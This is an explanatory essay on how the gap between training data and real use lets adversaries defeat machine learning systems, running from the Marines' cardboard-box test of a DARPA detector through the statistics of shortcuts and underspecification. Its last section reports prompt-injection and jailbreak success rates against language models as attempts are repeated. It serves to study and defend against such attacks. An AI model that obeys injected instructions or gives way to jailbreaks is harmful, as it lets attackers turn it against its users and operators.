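# The Gap Between Training Data and the Real World as a Weakness That Adversaries Can Exploit in AI Systems

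## What is the gap between training data and real use?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Builders collect a finite set of examples, adjust the program until it handles them well, and then use it in the real world, where it meets situations that the examples didn't cover. This mismatch usually makes the program somewhat less accurate. The harm can be far greater when someone wants the program to fail, because that person can search for the missing situations.

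A small military experiment suggests that finding such a gap can take little searching. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was developing a detector to warn infantry squads of people approaching them, under a program called Squad X. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the detector to supply it with data. On the seventh day, Phil Root, the Army officer who managed Squad X, proposed a game in which any Marine who could reach and touch the detector without setting it off would win.

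Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) describes how Marines approached a robot in the middle of a traffic circle. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another stripped a fir tree and walked up behind the branches. The press accounts don't say what the other three did, but Root told Scharre that of the eight Marines, "not a single one got detected," as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect people walking, and nothing in its six days of data resembled a somersault or a moving box.

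The evidence is one participant's recollection, published in a book. DARPA did not dispute it. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the episode appeared to be an early prototype test, and that the system beat expectations in the next experiment, in a far more challenging environment. DARPA has published no error rates for the game, and none of the accounts gives the share of ordinary walkers that the detector caught on the seventh day, or how often it raised false alarms. If it also missed half of the ordinary walkers, the somersaults explain less of its failure than the story suggests. Even eight independent misses would be consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 31% against tricks like these (the usual 95% confidence bound), and these misses were not independent, since at least four of the Marines worked in pairs. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result was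 no guide to what AI could do by 2023.

Nobody has published a date for the test either, but the best guess seems to be some time between 2016 and 2019. The spokesperson placed it in Squad X Core Technologies, and DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015) announced that program's first contracts in December 2015. Scharre's account describes Root as deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, a post he held from June 2019 to February 2022 according to DARPA's *Philip Root*, so the two probably spoke in those years and the test came earlier. It might have been part of the week of trials with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, that DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes, but that account mentions no such game, and a fir tree would be hard to find in the desert there.

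### The tank legend

Retellings of the Marines' game have already gotten some details wrong. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), a profile of Scharre by his old university, changes meters to yards. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* attributes to Root a sentence that Business Insider quotes as Scharre's. These errors are harmless, but a much older story about military image recognition shows where inaccurate retelling can lead.

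In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, told a story about Army researchers who trained a neural network, a program built from many simple connected units, to detect camouflaged tanks. In his account, they used 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly sorted all 100 photographs they had held back from training. But on the Pentagon's own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

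Yudkowsky said at the time that he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects about two dozen versions, concludes that there probably isn't one. The versions differ on whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under clouds, and on whether the story took place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. In some, the telltale clue is shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles on a network that found tanks, he had suggested that it was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. There is no indication that anyone ever confirmed his suggestion.

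The talk may well have concerned real work by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who published a method for recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. Their group was already interested in removing absolute brightness from images, which would have prevented the mistake in the story. But the Army classified the final reports, and the rumor was never corrected. By 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had published a nearly complete version of the story. They called it a legend, but Hubert did not use that word in his own book of the same year.

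The fault that the legend describes does exist, usually in a milder form. The essay cites a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a program trained to recognize cars in one collection of images fell from 57% to 36% accuracy on another, a serious loss but well short of collapse. Unlike the tank story, the Marines' game has a named witness and an agency that acknowledges the experiment. The network in the tank story fails because a misleading clue was in the photographs by chance and later disappeared, whereas the Marines deliberately looked for a weakness and found one within a day.

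### The basic terms

In the Squad X test, a *training example* would be a recording of a Marine walking, with a label that marks a person as present. (DARPA has not described the actual format.) The *model* is the mathematical function that turns sensor readings into a decision, and training adjusts the numbers inside it until its decisions agree with the labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the training stage, in which a model learns, from the deployment stage, in which it makes predictions on new, unlabeled data.

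The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training examples came from, along with how often each occurred. The *deployment distribution* is the range of situations the system meets in use, and how often each occurs. The training distribution for the Marines' detector was narrow because the examples came from only six days and showed people walking. Frequency matters too. If one Marine had crawled past for a minute during those six days, crawling would have been part of the training distribution, but such a rare example would have done little to train the model to detect it. Root explained to Scharre that people are a hard target because their appearance varies. A tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a walking person looks different from a standing one, and different again with a weapon.

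*Distribution shift* is any difference between the training and deployment distributions. Statisticians sort it into several formal kinds according to what has changed. Shift that builds up over time is called *concept drift*, as when criminals keep rewriting their malware after a detector has been trained.

An *out-of-distribution input* is a kind of input that was absent or nearly absent from the training data. Vassilev and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for data collected at a different time and possibly under different conditions. By that standard, a Marine walking past on the seventh day could count too, so the narrower sense is more useful for explaining what went wrong. Even in the narrower sense, the difference from the training data is a matter of degree. A somersaulting Marine is still a human body, and a model that could recognize bodies in a wider range of positions might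 have detected him. The box is a harder case because it may leave no person in view. A human guard would still stop it, because boxes do not normally cross a traffic circle or have laughter coming from inside.

Designers can build in expectations about where people will appear. In *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, Root told Stone that the Squad X team trained ground robots to prioritize doors and windows, so that they would find people as soon as they came out. That is a sensible assumption about the deployment distribution in a town, but an intruder who knows about it will avoid the door.

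A detector can make two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a threat that it misses, such as each of the eight Marines in the game. A *false positive* is a harmless case that it flags, such as a stray dog or a branch moving in the wind. Many detectors produce a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be before the alarm sounds. Lowering that threshold catches more intruders but also causes more false alarms. A machine that sounded the alarm at everything that moved would have detected all eight Marines, but a squad on patrol would soon have switched it off because of the false alarms. Vassilev and colleagues point out that detectors in cybersecurity need very low rates of both errors at once, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

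An *adversary* is someone who chooses inputs, or alters training data, to make a system fail. The Marines were invited to play this part. A *threat model* states what the adversary wants, knows and can do. The Marines wanted to touch the robot undetected. They could change their posture and movement and use any props lying around, but nothing in the accounts suggests that they had access to the software. They presumably didn't know how the model worked inside, but they appear to have been the same Marines who had spent six days walking in front of the robot, so they knew what its training data looked like. Vassilev and colleagues call full knowledge of a system *white-box*, minimal or no knowledge *black-box*, and the cases between *gray-box*. The Marines were gray-box adversaries. They were better placed than an enemy meeting the robot for the first time, so the game is weaker evidence of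 how such an enemy would have done.

### Accident, evasion and tampering

If a detector ignores a cardboard box with a person behind it, the recording alone is not enough to determine what kind of failure occurred.

A detector's failure may be accidental. For example, a supply clerk might bring the squad a box that happens to cover most of his body, when the detector's training data included nothing similar. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures, which come from design flaws or inaccuracy, from the field of adversarial machine learning.

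It may be an *evasion attack*, an input that someone chooses or alters at the time of use so that a trained system gets it wrong. The Marines' game was one, although much of the research on evasion concerns changes to an image too small for a person to notice, and a fir tree is easy to see. Vassilev and colleagues include masks and wigs among their real-world cases. The essential features of evasion are that the model has finished learning and the adversary controls what it receives, and the Marines' game had both.

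Or someone may have tampered with the training data, which researchers call *data poisoning*. The Marines could have done this, since they supplied the data. If they had carried boxes for part of the six days, and an accomplice had labeled those recordings as empty, the model would have learned to ignore people with boxes. The attack would have been over before the robot was put to use at the traffic circle, where the failure would appear.

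The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Collecting a wider range of examples makes accidents rarer, and testers can estimate how often they happen by sampling ordinary use. Sampling is much less useful for estimating evasion, because its frequency depends on how hard people try. More data may even make poisoning worse if it comes from the same tainted source, so defenders also have to check where data came from and who handled it. Data security guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and other American and foreign agencies (NSA, 2025) likewise treats poisoned data and data drift as separate risks with separate countermeasures. One kind of failure can still lead to another, since the clerk who notices that the alarm stayed silent has found a method that he or anyone he tells can use on purpose.

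### Why security work is different

An AI system performs a security function when its job is to detect people or things that threaten whoever relies on it, such as intruders on a site, malware on a computer, weapons in a bag, fraudulent payments, or misuse of a chatbot by its users. The people behind these threats have a reason to change their methods to avoid detection. A machine that sorts cucumbers by quality faces no such opponent, so it meets odd cucumbers only as often as farms produce them.

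Suppose a detector misses 2% of the people who walk up to it and all of those who somersault, and that one visitor in 10,000 somersaults. Its overall miss rate is 0.9999 × 2% + 0.0001 × 100%, or about 2.01%. A tester who sampled visitors at random would hardly notice the somersault problem, and ignoring it would do little harm as long as visitors had no motive to exploit it. Once intruders hear of it, they all somersault, which shifts the deployment distribution and raises the miss rate among intruders to 100% without any change to the model.

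People do behave this way when money is at stake, often using simple props. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for American state agencies. To claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic, some people wore masks, while others used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. The figure counts only the attempts the company noticed and doesn't measure how many succeeded. Some did succeed. Federal prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who used wigs and fake driver's licenses to pass the same service's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

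Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study by Giovanni Apruzzese and others of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. The researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, blurred or partly masked images, and had used none of the mathematical optimization that much of the research literature focuses on.

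## Why do systems trained on finite data fail on situations they have not seen?

A useful machine learning model must handle examples that were not in its training data. A spam filter, for example, receives messages every day that nobody has written before, and it sorts most of them correctly. The mathematical reason to expect this assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, an assumption the Marines broke on the seventh day.

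### What a good test score guarantees

Suppose that builders finish a detector, collect n fresh cases that played no part in its training, and count the share that it gets wrong. That share is the *measured error*. The *true error* is the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution that the cases came from. If the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two errors are likely to be:

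P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the error measured on a random set of test cases differs from the true error by ε or more. Setting the right side to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000 test cases, ε is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a detector gets 3% of those cases wrong, its true error is between about 1.6% and 4.4%, at 95% confidence.

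The formula doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to a ten-line rule and a network with a billion parameters. But it holds only if builders settle on the detector before they look at the test cases. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, warns against using the same test cases repeatedly. If builders try 20 detectors on them, and each has an independent 5% chance of a misleading score, there is a 64% chance that at least one score will be misleading. The test cases must also be independent of each other. Ten thousand video frames of the same eight Marines amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent cases, because each frame is almost identical to the one before it.

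The guarantee also applies only to average performance, so a system can meet it and still fail completely on a rare kind of input, such as the one visitor in 10,000 who somersaults.

### What can change between training and use

If the Squad X team had set aside some of its six days of recordings as a test, the detector might have scored very well, and the guarantee would have held for walking Marines. No such guarantee exists if the deployment distribution can differ from the training distribution in any way. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives an extreme example in which the photographs stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could detect that change from the photographs alone. Researchers therefore assume that some part of the relationship between the inputs, x, and their correct labels, y, stays fixed.

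Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct label for any particular input doesn't. For example, "person" was still the correct label for the somersaulting Marines, but the detector's training data contained no somersaulting people.

Under *label shift*, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a phishing filter catches 95% of phishing messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half of the messages in the builders' test set are phishing, 99% of the filter's alarms will be correct. In an office where one message in 1,000 is phishing, only about 9% of the alarms will be correct. The filter is no worse at recognizing either kind of message, but the staff will soon learn to ignore its alarms.

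In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes. For example, a company's technicians might use a remote-control program for years, until intruders adopt it and the company bans it. The file is identical, but its correct label is now "threat", so the old labels are wrong. Concept shift is easily confused with concept drift, which describes the timing of a shift and can involve any of these changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also uses "concept shift" for the arrival of a new class, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

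### Why reweighting cannot help with the box

Covariate shift has a standard remedy, *importance weighting*. Write p(x) for the probability of an input in the training distribution and q(x) for its probability in deployment. The average error in deployment is the sum of q(x) × error(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

Σ q(x) × error(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × error(x)

The right side is an average over the training distribution, with each example weighted by q(x)/p(x). Builders who know roughly how common each situation will be in deployment can therefore estimate deployment error from data drawn from the training distribution, or train on the reweighted examples.

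Suppose a detector misses 2% of people by day and 12% at night, and 90% of its recordings come from daytime and 10% from night. Its average miss rate on such data is 3%. If the squad will use it equally by day and night, the builders can weight each day recording by 0.5/0.9 and each night recording by 0.5/0.1. The reweighted miss rate is 7%, which is correct for the new conditions and requires no new labels.

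Now suppose that a tenth of the people approach under a cardboard box, the rest are split evenly between day and night, and the detector misses everyone under a box. The true miss rate is 0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 12% + 0.10 × 100%, or 16.3%. But the training data contain no boxes, so p(x) is zero there. The weight would have to be infinite, and there is no recording to apply it to. The calculation therefore omits the third term and gives 6.3%. The detector looks slightly better than before because people under boxes have replaced some of the people whose misses were counted.

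Whenever deployment includes cases that have zero probability in training, the reweighted average error is lower than the true one for every classifier, as Fang, Lu and colleagues proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023). Their proof uses a measure of error that is always above zero, as the measures used in training usually are. In a small demonstration, they trained a classifier on two squares of a four-square grid and tested it on all four. Reweighting still worked with one arrangement of the colors but failed completely with another. Their own method worked on both, but it needed a labeled example from each missing square, so a builder who wanted to apply it to the Marines would have to anticipate the box.

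Situations that are rare in training, rather than absent, cause a milder version of this problem. If crawlers make up one in 10,000 training examples and one in ten people in deployment, each crawler gets a weight of 1,000, and the whole estimate may depend on a single odd recording. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a modified ratio that cannot exceed a fixed limit. This makes the estimate steadier but gives crawlers too little weight. The basic method still requires that nothing possible in deployment has zero probability in training, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) states.

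### A bound on error in a new setting

Reweighting aims to calculate the new error exactly. A more modest aim is to put a ceiling on it. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, and leaving aside sampling error for the moment, it has the form

deployment error ≤ training-distribution error + ½d + λ

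The first term on the right is the true error on the training distribution, which an ordinary test can estimate.

The *divergence*, d, measures how much training and deployment inputs differ in ways that can affect this type of model's answers. For any two models that the training method could have produced, we can compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs. If two models give the same answers throughout training but opposite answers on cardboard boxes, we can't use the training labels to choose between them.

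The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model of this type could achieve on the two distributions. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then serves a new user. If the new user considers newsletters spam and the others don't, no single filter can satisfy them all, and λ will be large. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the same labeling rule is correct in both settings and the model can express it.

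For the cardboard box, λ may well be small, since a human guard can recognize both a walking Marine and a moving box as suspicious. But the divergence d reaches its maximum of 2 if all the intruders come under boxes and two possible models agree on every walker but disagree on every box. The bound is then at least 100%, which gives no information because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Builders have to estimate the divergence from examples, which introduces sampling error, and the full theorem adds a term to the bound to account for it. For a simple linear model with ten input measurements and 10,000 unlabeled examples from each distribution, this term is about 60 percentage points. It grows with the complexity of the model, so the bound gives no useful number for a large neural network.

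A high bound doesn't mean that the model will fail. The bound considers the worst pair of models, and the builders' own model may do much better. According to *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), later researchers obtained a tighter bound by fixing one member of the pair as the trained model. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that such bounds "inevitably" contain a term for the divergence between the two sets of inputs. Estimating that term requires samples from deployment, and builders are unlikely to have samples of an adversary's inputs in advance.

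### How rare situations go missing

Builders can try to close the gap by collecting more data, but covering rare situations through ordinary sampling takes a lot of it. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 cases, the chance that 10,000 independent samples contain no example of it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 samples. Even then, builders should expect only three examples, which is probably too few for the model to learn much from. To expect a hundred, they would need a million samples.

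Rare situations matter when there are many of them. Suppose there are 1,000, each with a frequency of one in 10,000. Together they account for a tenth of the system's inputs. A training set of 10,000 samples will lack about 370 of them, so roughly 3.7% of later inputs will be of a kind that the training data did not contain.

Combinations of rare conditions are even harder to capture in training data because their probabilities multiply. Suppose one person in 50 crawls, one in ten comes at dusk, one in ten comes in the rain and one in 20 carries something large. If these conditions are independent, only one person in 100,000 meets all four, and a sample of 10,000 people has about a 90% chance of not including anyone who does. Six conditions with ten possible values each give a million combinations, and 10,000 recordings can cover at most 1% of them. Real conditions cluster, so some combinations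 are more common than this arithmetic suggests, but an intruder can deliberately choose a rare one.

A model doesn't need an example of every combination. If it has learned what a crawling person looks like and how rain changes a picture, it may handle a crawling person in the rain without further training. Whether it does depends on which rule it learned from its training examples, and its builders usually don't know which rule that is.

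### Shortcuts

Many rules can fit the same examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ from it. In one small experiment, the researchers trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned where stars appear instead of what they look like.

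At least three rules would have passed the first test: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test with the original arrangement could distinguish between them, however many pictures it contained. Hoeffding's guarantee was equally valid for this network and for one that had learned the shapes.

Larger systems have made the same kind of mistake. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others. The tank legend describes a similar failure, but researchers documented this one. Another image classifier failed to recognize cows on a beach because most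 cows in its training pictures stood on grass.

Networks learn the background instead of the animal partly because training rewards any feature that separates the classes, whether or not it has anything to do with the definition of a cow. Once a simple cue works, the usual training objective also does little to make a network use more evidence. The network's design matters too. The star-and-moon network was of a type that can easily use position, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, would not have taken that shortcut. They also argue that collecting more data rarely removes shortcuts, because a bigger collection tends to have the same biases. If nearly all photographed cows stand on grass, a network will learn to rely on grass whether it trains on a million photographs or a billion. Broader data would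 help more, since even a modest number of cows on beaches would weaken the cue.

The Marines' game may be a case of shortcut learning. That fits Scharre's explanation that the detector had learned to detect people walking, but nobody has published an analysis of which features it used. It may have relied on an upright outline, the rhythm of a stride, or something that no person would think of.

### Underspecification

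When several rules pass the test, the data sometimes determine which one the model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information that was not in the pictures, so the most accurate rule on that data had to use them. Anyone who trained a model properly on those pictures would expect the same fault.

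But often many rules fit the training data equally well, and arbitrary details of the training process determine which one the system learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.2 per day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. Both pairs of values fit the early data, yet under the standard equations the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%.

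D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of just 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

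Average accuracy on the pixelated pictures was only 19.7%, so most of the loss was common to all 50 copies, and the differences between them were small by comparison. Underspecification explains those differences but not the shared loss. The copies also disagreed more on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two of them gave different answers for 51% of its pictures, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same categories. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because models that are wrong more often have more ways to disagree.

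The medical example is more worrying because the conditions were less extreme. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of pictures from that camera did not seem to account for this (p = 0.007). Two copies gave about equally reliable probability estimates on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the fifth. A hospital could not have used the standard test to tell which of the two it was buying.

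Language models showed the same pattern. The researchers produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human judgments about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the versions varied much more in how closely their associations between professions and gender followed the actual share of women in those jobs, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

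Shortcuts and underspecification overlap, since the seed can determine which shortcut a model learns, but they need different fixes. If the ink marks are the best predictor in the data, retraining with a new seed will reproduce the problem, and the builders have to change the data or the objective. If a good rule fits the data at least as well as a bad one, a further test can identify a better copy of the model, provided someone knows what to test for.

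### Why a model can be wrong and confident

Many models don't become less confident when given unfamiliar inputs, though it would help if they did. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern that standard image networks classify as a guitar with high certainty, even though it looks nothing like a musical instrument to most people.

One reason is the way a classifier usually calculates its confidence. The network gives each class a score, and a formula called *softmax* converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, the percentages depend only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring class 88%, and a difference of 10 gives it more than 99.99%. If the only classes are "person" and "no person", softmax has to divide the full 100% between them, even for an input that resembles nothing in the training data. A high percentage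 means that one score is much higher than the other, which is no evidence that the network was trained on similar inputs.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network, the ReLU network, approaches 100% confidence as almost any input is scaled up. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. These units divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the difference between the top two scores almost always grows in proportion to the multiplier, and the confidence rises with it.

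The proof applies to inputs whose values can grow without limit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixel values are bounded, so confidence cannot become arbitrarily high for images. Hein and colleagues also found a training method that lowers a network's confidence on images far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates far from the training data, which provably prevents runaway confidence. These remedies work best for inputs that are very unlike the training data, and a cardboard box in a traffic circle may not be different enough. Its pixels form a fairly ordinary street scene with no visible person, and the training data probably contained many such scenes, correctly labeled as empty.

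### How well these accounts have held up

The two main papers on shortcuts and underspecification date from 2020, when image classifiers were much weaker than they are now. Newer work supports the general picture but finds more variation.

In a 2025 review of the field, Tamang and colleagues still describe models as very likely to pick up misleading cues under covariate shift. They add that the field has no settled best practice for detecting a shift in complex data such as images. So a user may not notice that the deployment distribution has changed until the errors become obvious.

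*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) examines when a model will rely on a misleading cue. It studies data with one reliable feature that always matches the correct label and a misleading cue that matches it only most of the time. How much a classifier relies on the cue depends on how often the cue matches the label and how easy each feature is to distinguish. If the reliable feature is easier to distinguish, the classifier may use it even when the misleading cue matches the label in 95% of the training data. Reliance on misleading cues therefore varies in degree, and builders can influence it. The mathematical analysis covers only simple linear classifiers, and the experiments use artificial data, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to real systems such as security cameras.

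The evidence on random seeds is mixed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, a 2025 workshop paper on medical imaging, simulates the effect of the variation between seeds found in earlier studies. The more results vary between seeds, the stronger the evidence must be to show that one model is better than another. But *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports mostly stable results on grammar tests for language models trained with three different seeds. The few grammatical patterns on which results varied most between seeds tended to be ones that the models had learned less well. Three seeds and one narrow skill can't settle much, but I would guess that seeds matter least where training data are plentiful and the test resembles them, which D'Amour and colleagues would also predict.

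If copies of a model disagree on strange inputs, their disagreement could serve as a warning, and D'Amour and colleagues note that averaging over many retrained copies does help to detect unfamiliar inputs. Asking a single model the same question repeatedly takes less computation but seems to be a poor substitute. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on programming tasks whose descriptions lacked necessary details, so the request was underspecified rather than the training. Each model wrote ten programs per task. On one standard set of short Python problems, all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test. In those cases, a user who took agreement as a sign of clear instructions would not have been alerted to the missing details.

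## What changes when an adversary chooses the inputs?

An ordinary error rate is an average over inputs that arrive by chance, but an adversary looks for the inputs the system handles worst. To predict how a system will perform under attack, we need a different formula and some idea of how hard the adversary will search.

### From average error to worst-case error

Write L(x, y) for the loss on an input x whose correct label is y. In the simplest version, L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The ordinary error rate is then

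average error = E[L(x, y)]

where E means the average over inputs from a given distribution. Now let Δ(x) be the set of changes that the adversary can make to x, and let δ be any one of them. The error rate under attack is

worst-case error = E[max L(x + δ, y)]

where "max" picks the most harmful δ in Δ(x). Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use these two averages to contrast ordinary training with training against an adversary. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made worst-case error the quantity that training should minimize, an approach with roots in the work of the statistician Abraham Wald.

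Suppose 100 people approach a detector and it misses two of them, an average error of 2%. If another 30 could have escaped notice by crouching, the worst-case error is 32% when people can only walk or crouch. If all 100 could have escaped notice by hiding under a box, the worst-case error is 100% when boxes are also allowed. The detector is the same in each case, so a worst-case figure means little without a threat model that lists the changes an adversary can make.

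Even the worst-case formula draws the starting input x at random from the distribution. A spammer writes the whole message and has no starting input to alter. An adversary like that needs only one input that makes the system fail, so what matters in practice is how long it takes to find one.

### How quickly a search succeeds

Suppose a system errs on one input in 10,000. If every try has the same chance p of causing an error, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

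1 − (1 − p)^k

because the search comes up empty only if all k tries fail. For 1,000 ordinary inputs this gives 9.5%, so a tester who checks that many will most likely see no errors at all. An adversary who tries 50,000 varied inputs has a 99.3% chance of finding one. At one try per second, that takes about 14 hours.

An adversary has to find a working input only once and can reuse it until somebody fixes the fault. Suppose that 1% of the system's traffic becomes hostile and that these inputs cause an error 90% of the time. The overall error rate is then 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 0.91%. That is 91 times the old rate of 0.01%, and hostile inputs cause nearly 99% of the errors. Yet the system's overall accuracy is still above 99%, so an operator who looks only at that figure could miss the attack.

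Real attempts are seldom independent. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a failed input 50,000 times achieves no more than trying it once. Targets also differ in how easy they are to attack. The security firm Gray Swan tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. It measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the adversary's aim. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts with equal chances would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten and 99% with 100.

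A simple mixture comes close to the measured figures. If each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time against 63% of the targets and never against the rest, the success rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that any target is immune. Newer models show a similar shortfall. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, where the formula predicts 38%. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

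Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used data on 159 harmful requests to study repeated attempts at *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to do what its builders trained it to refuse. For any single request, the success rate rose with the number of tries as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose much more slowly because some requests had a tiny chance of success per try. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, for which every request eventually worked.

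Hard targets slow down only the attackers who need those particular targets, because an attacker who would be satisfied with any success can move on to easier ones. For n different inputs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that input i causes a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the aggregate risk. Suppose 999 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer and one prompt has a 50% chance. The average is about 0.05%, but the aggregate risk is just over 50%. Jones and colleagues point out that a small test can miss such a prompt even when test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, because deployment involves so many more inputs.

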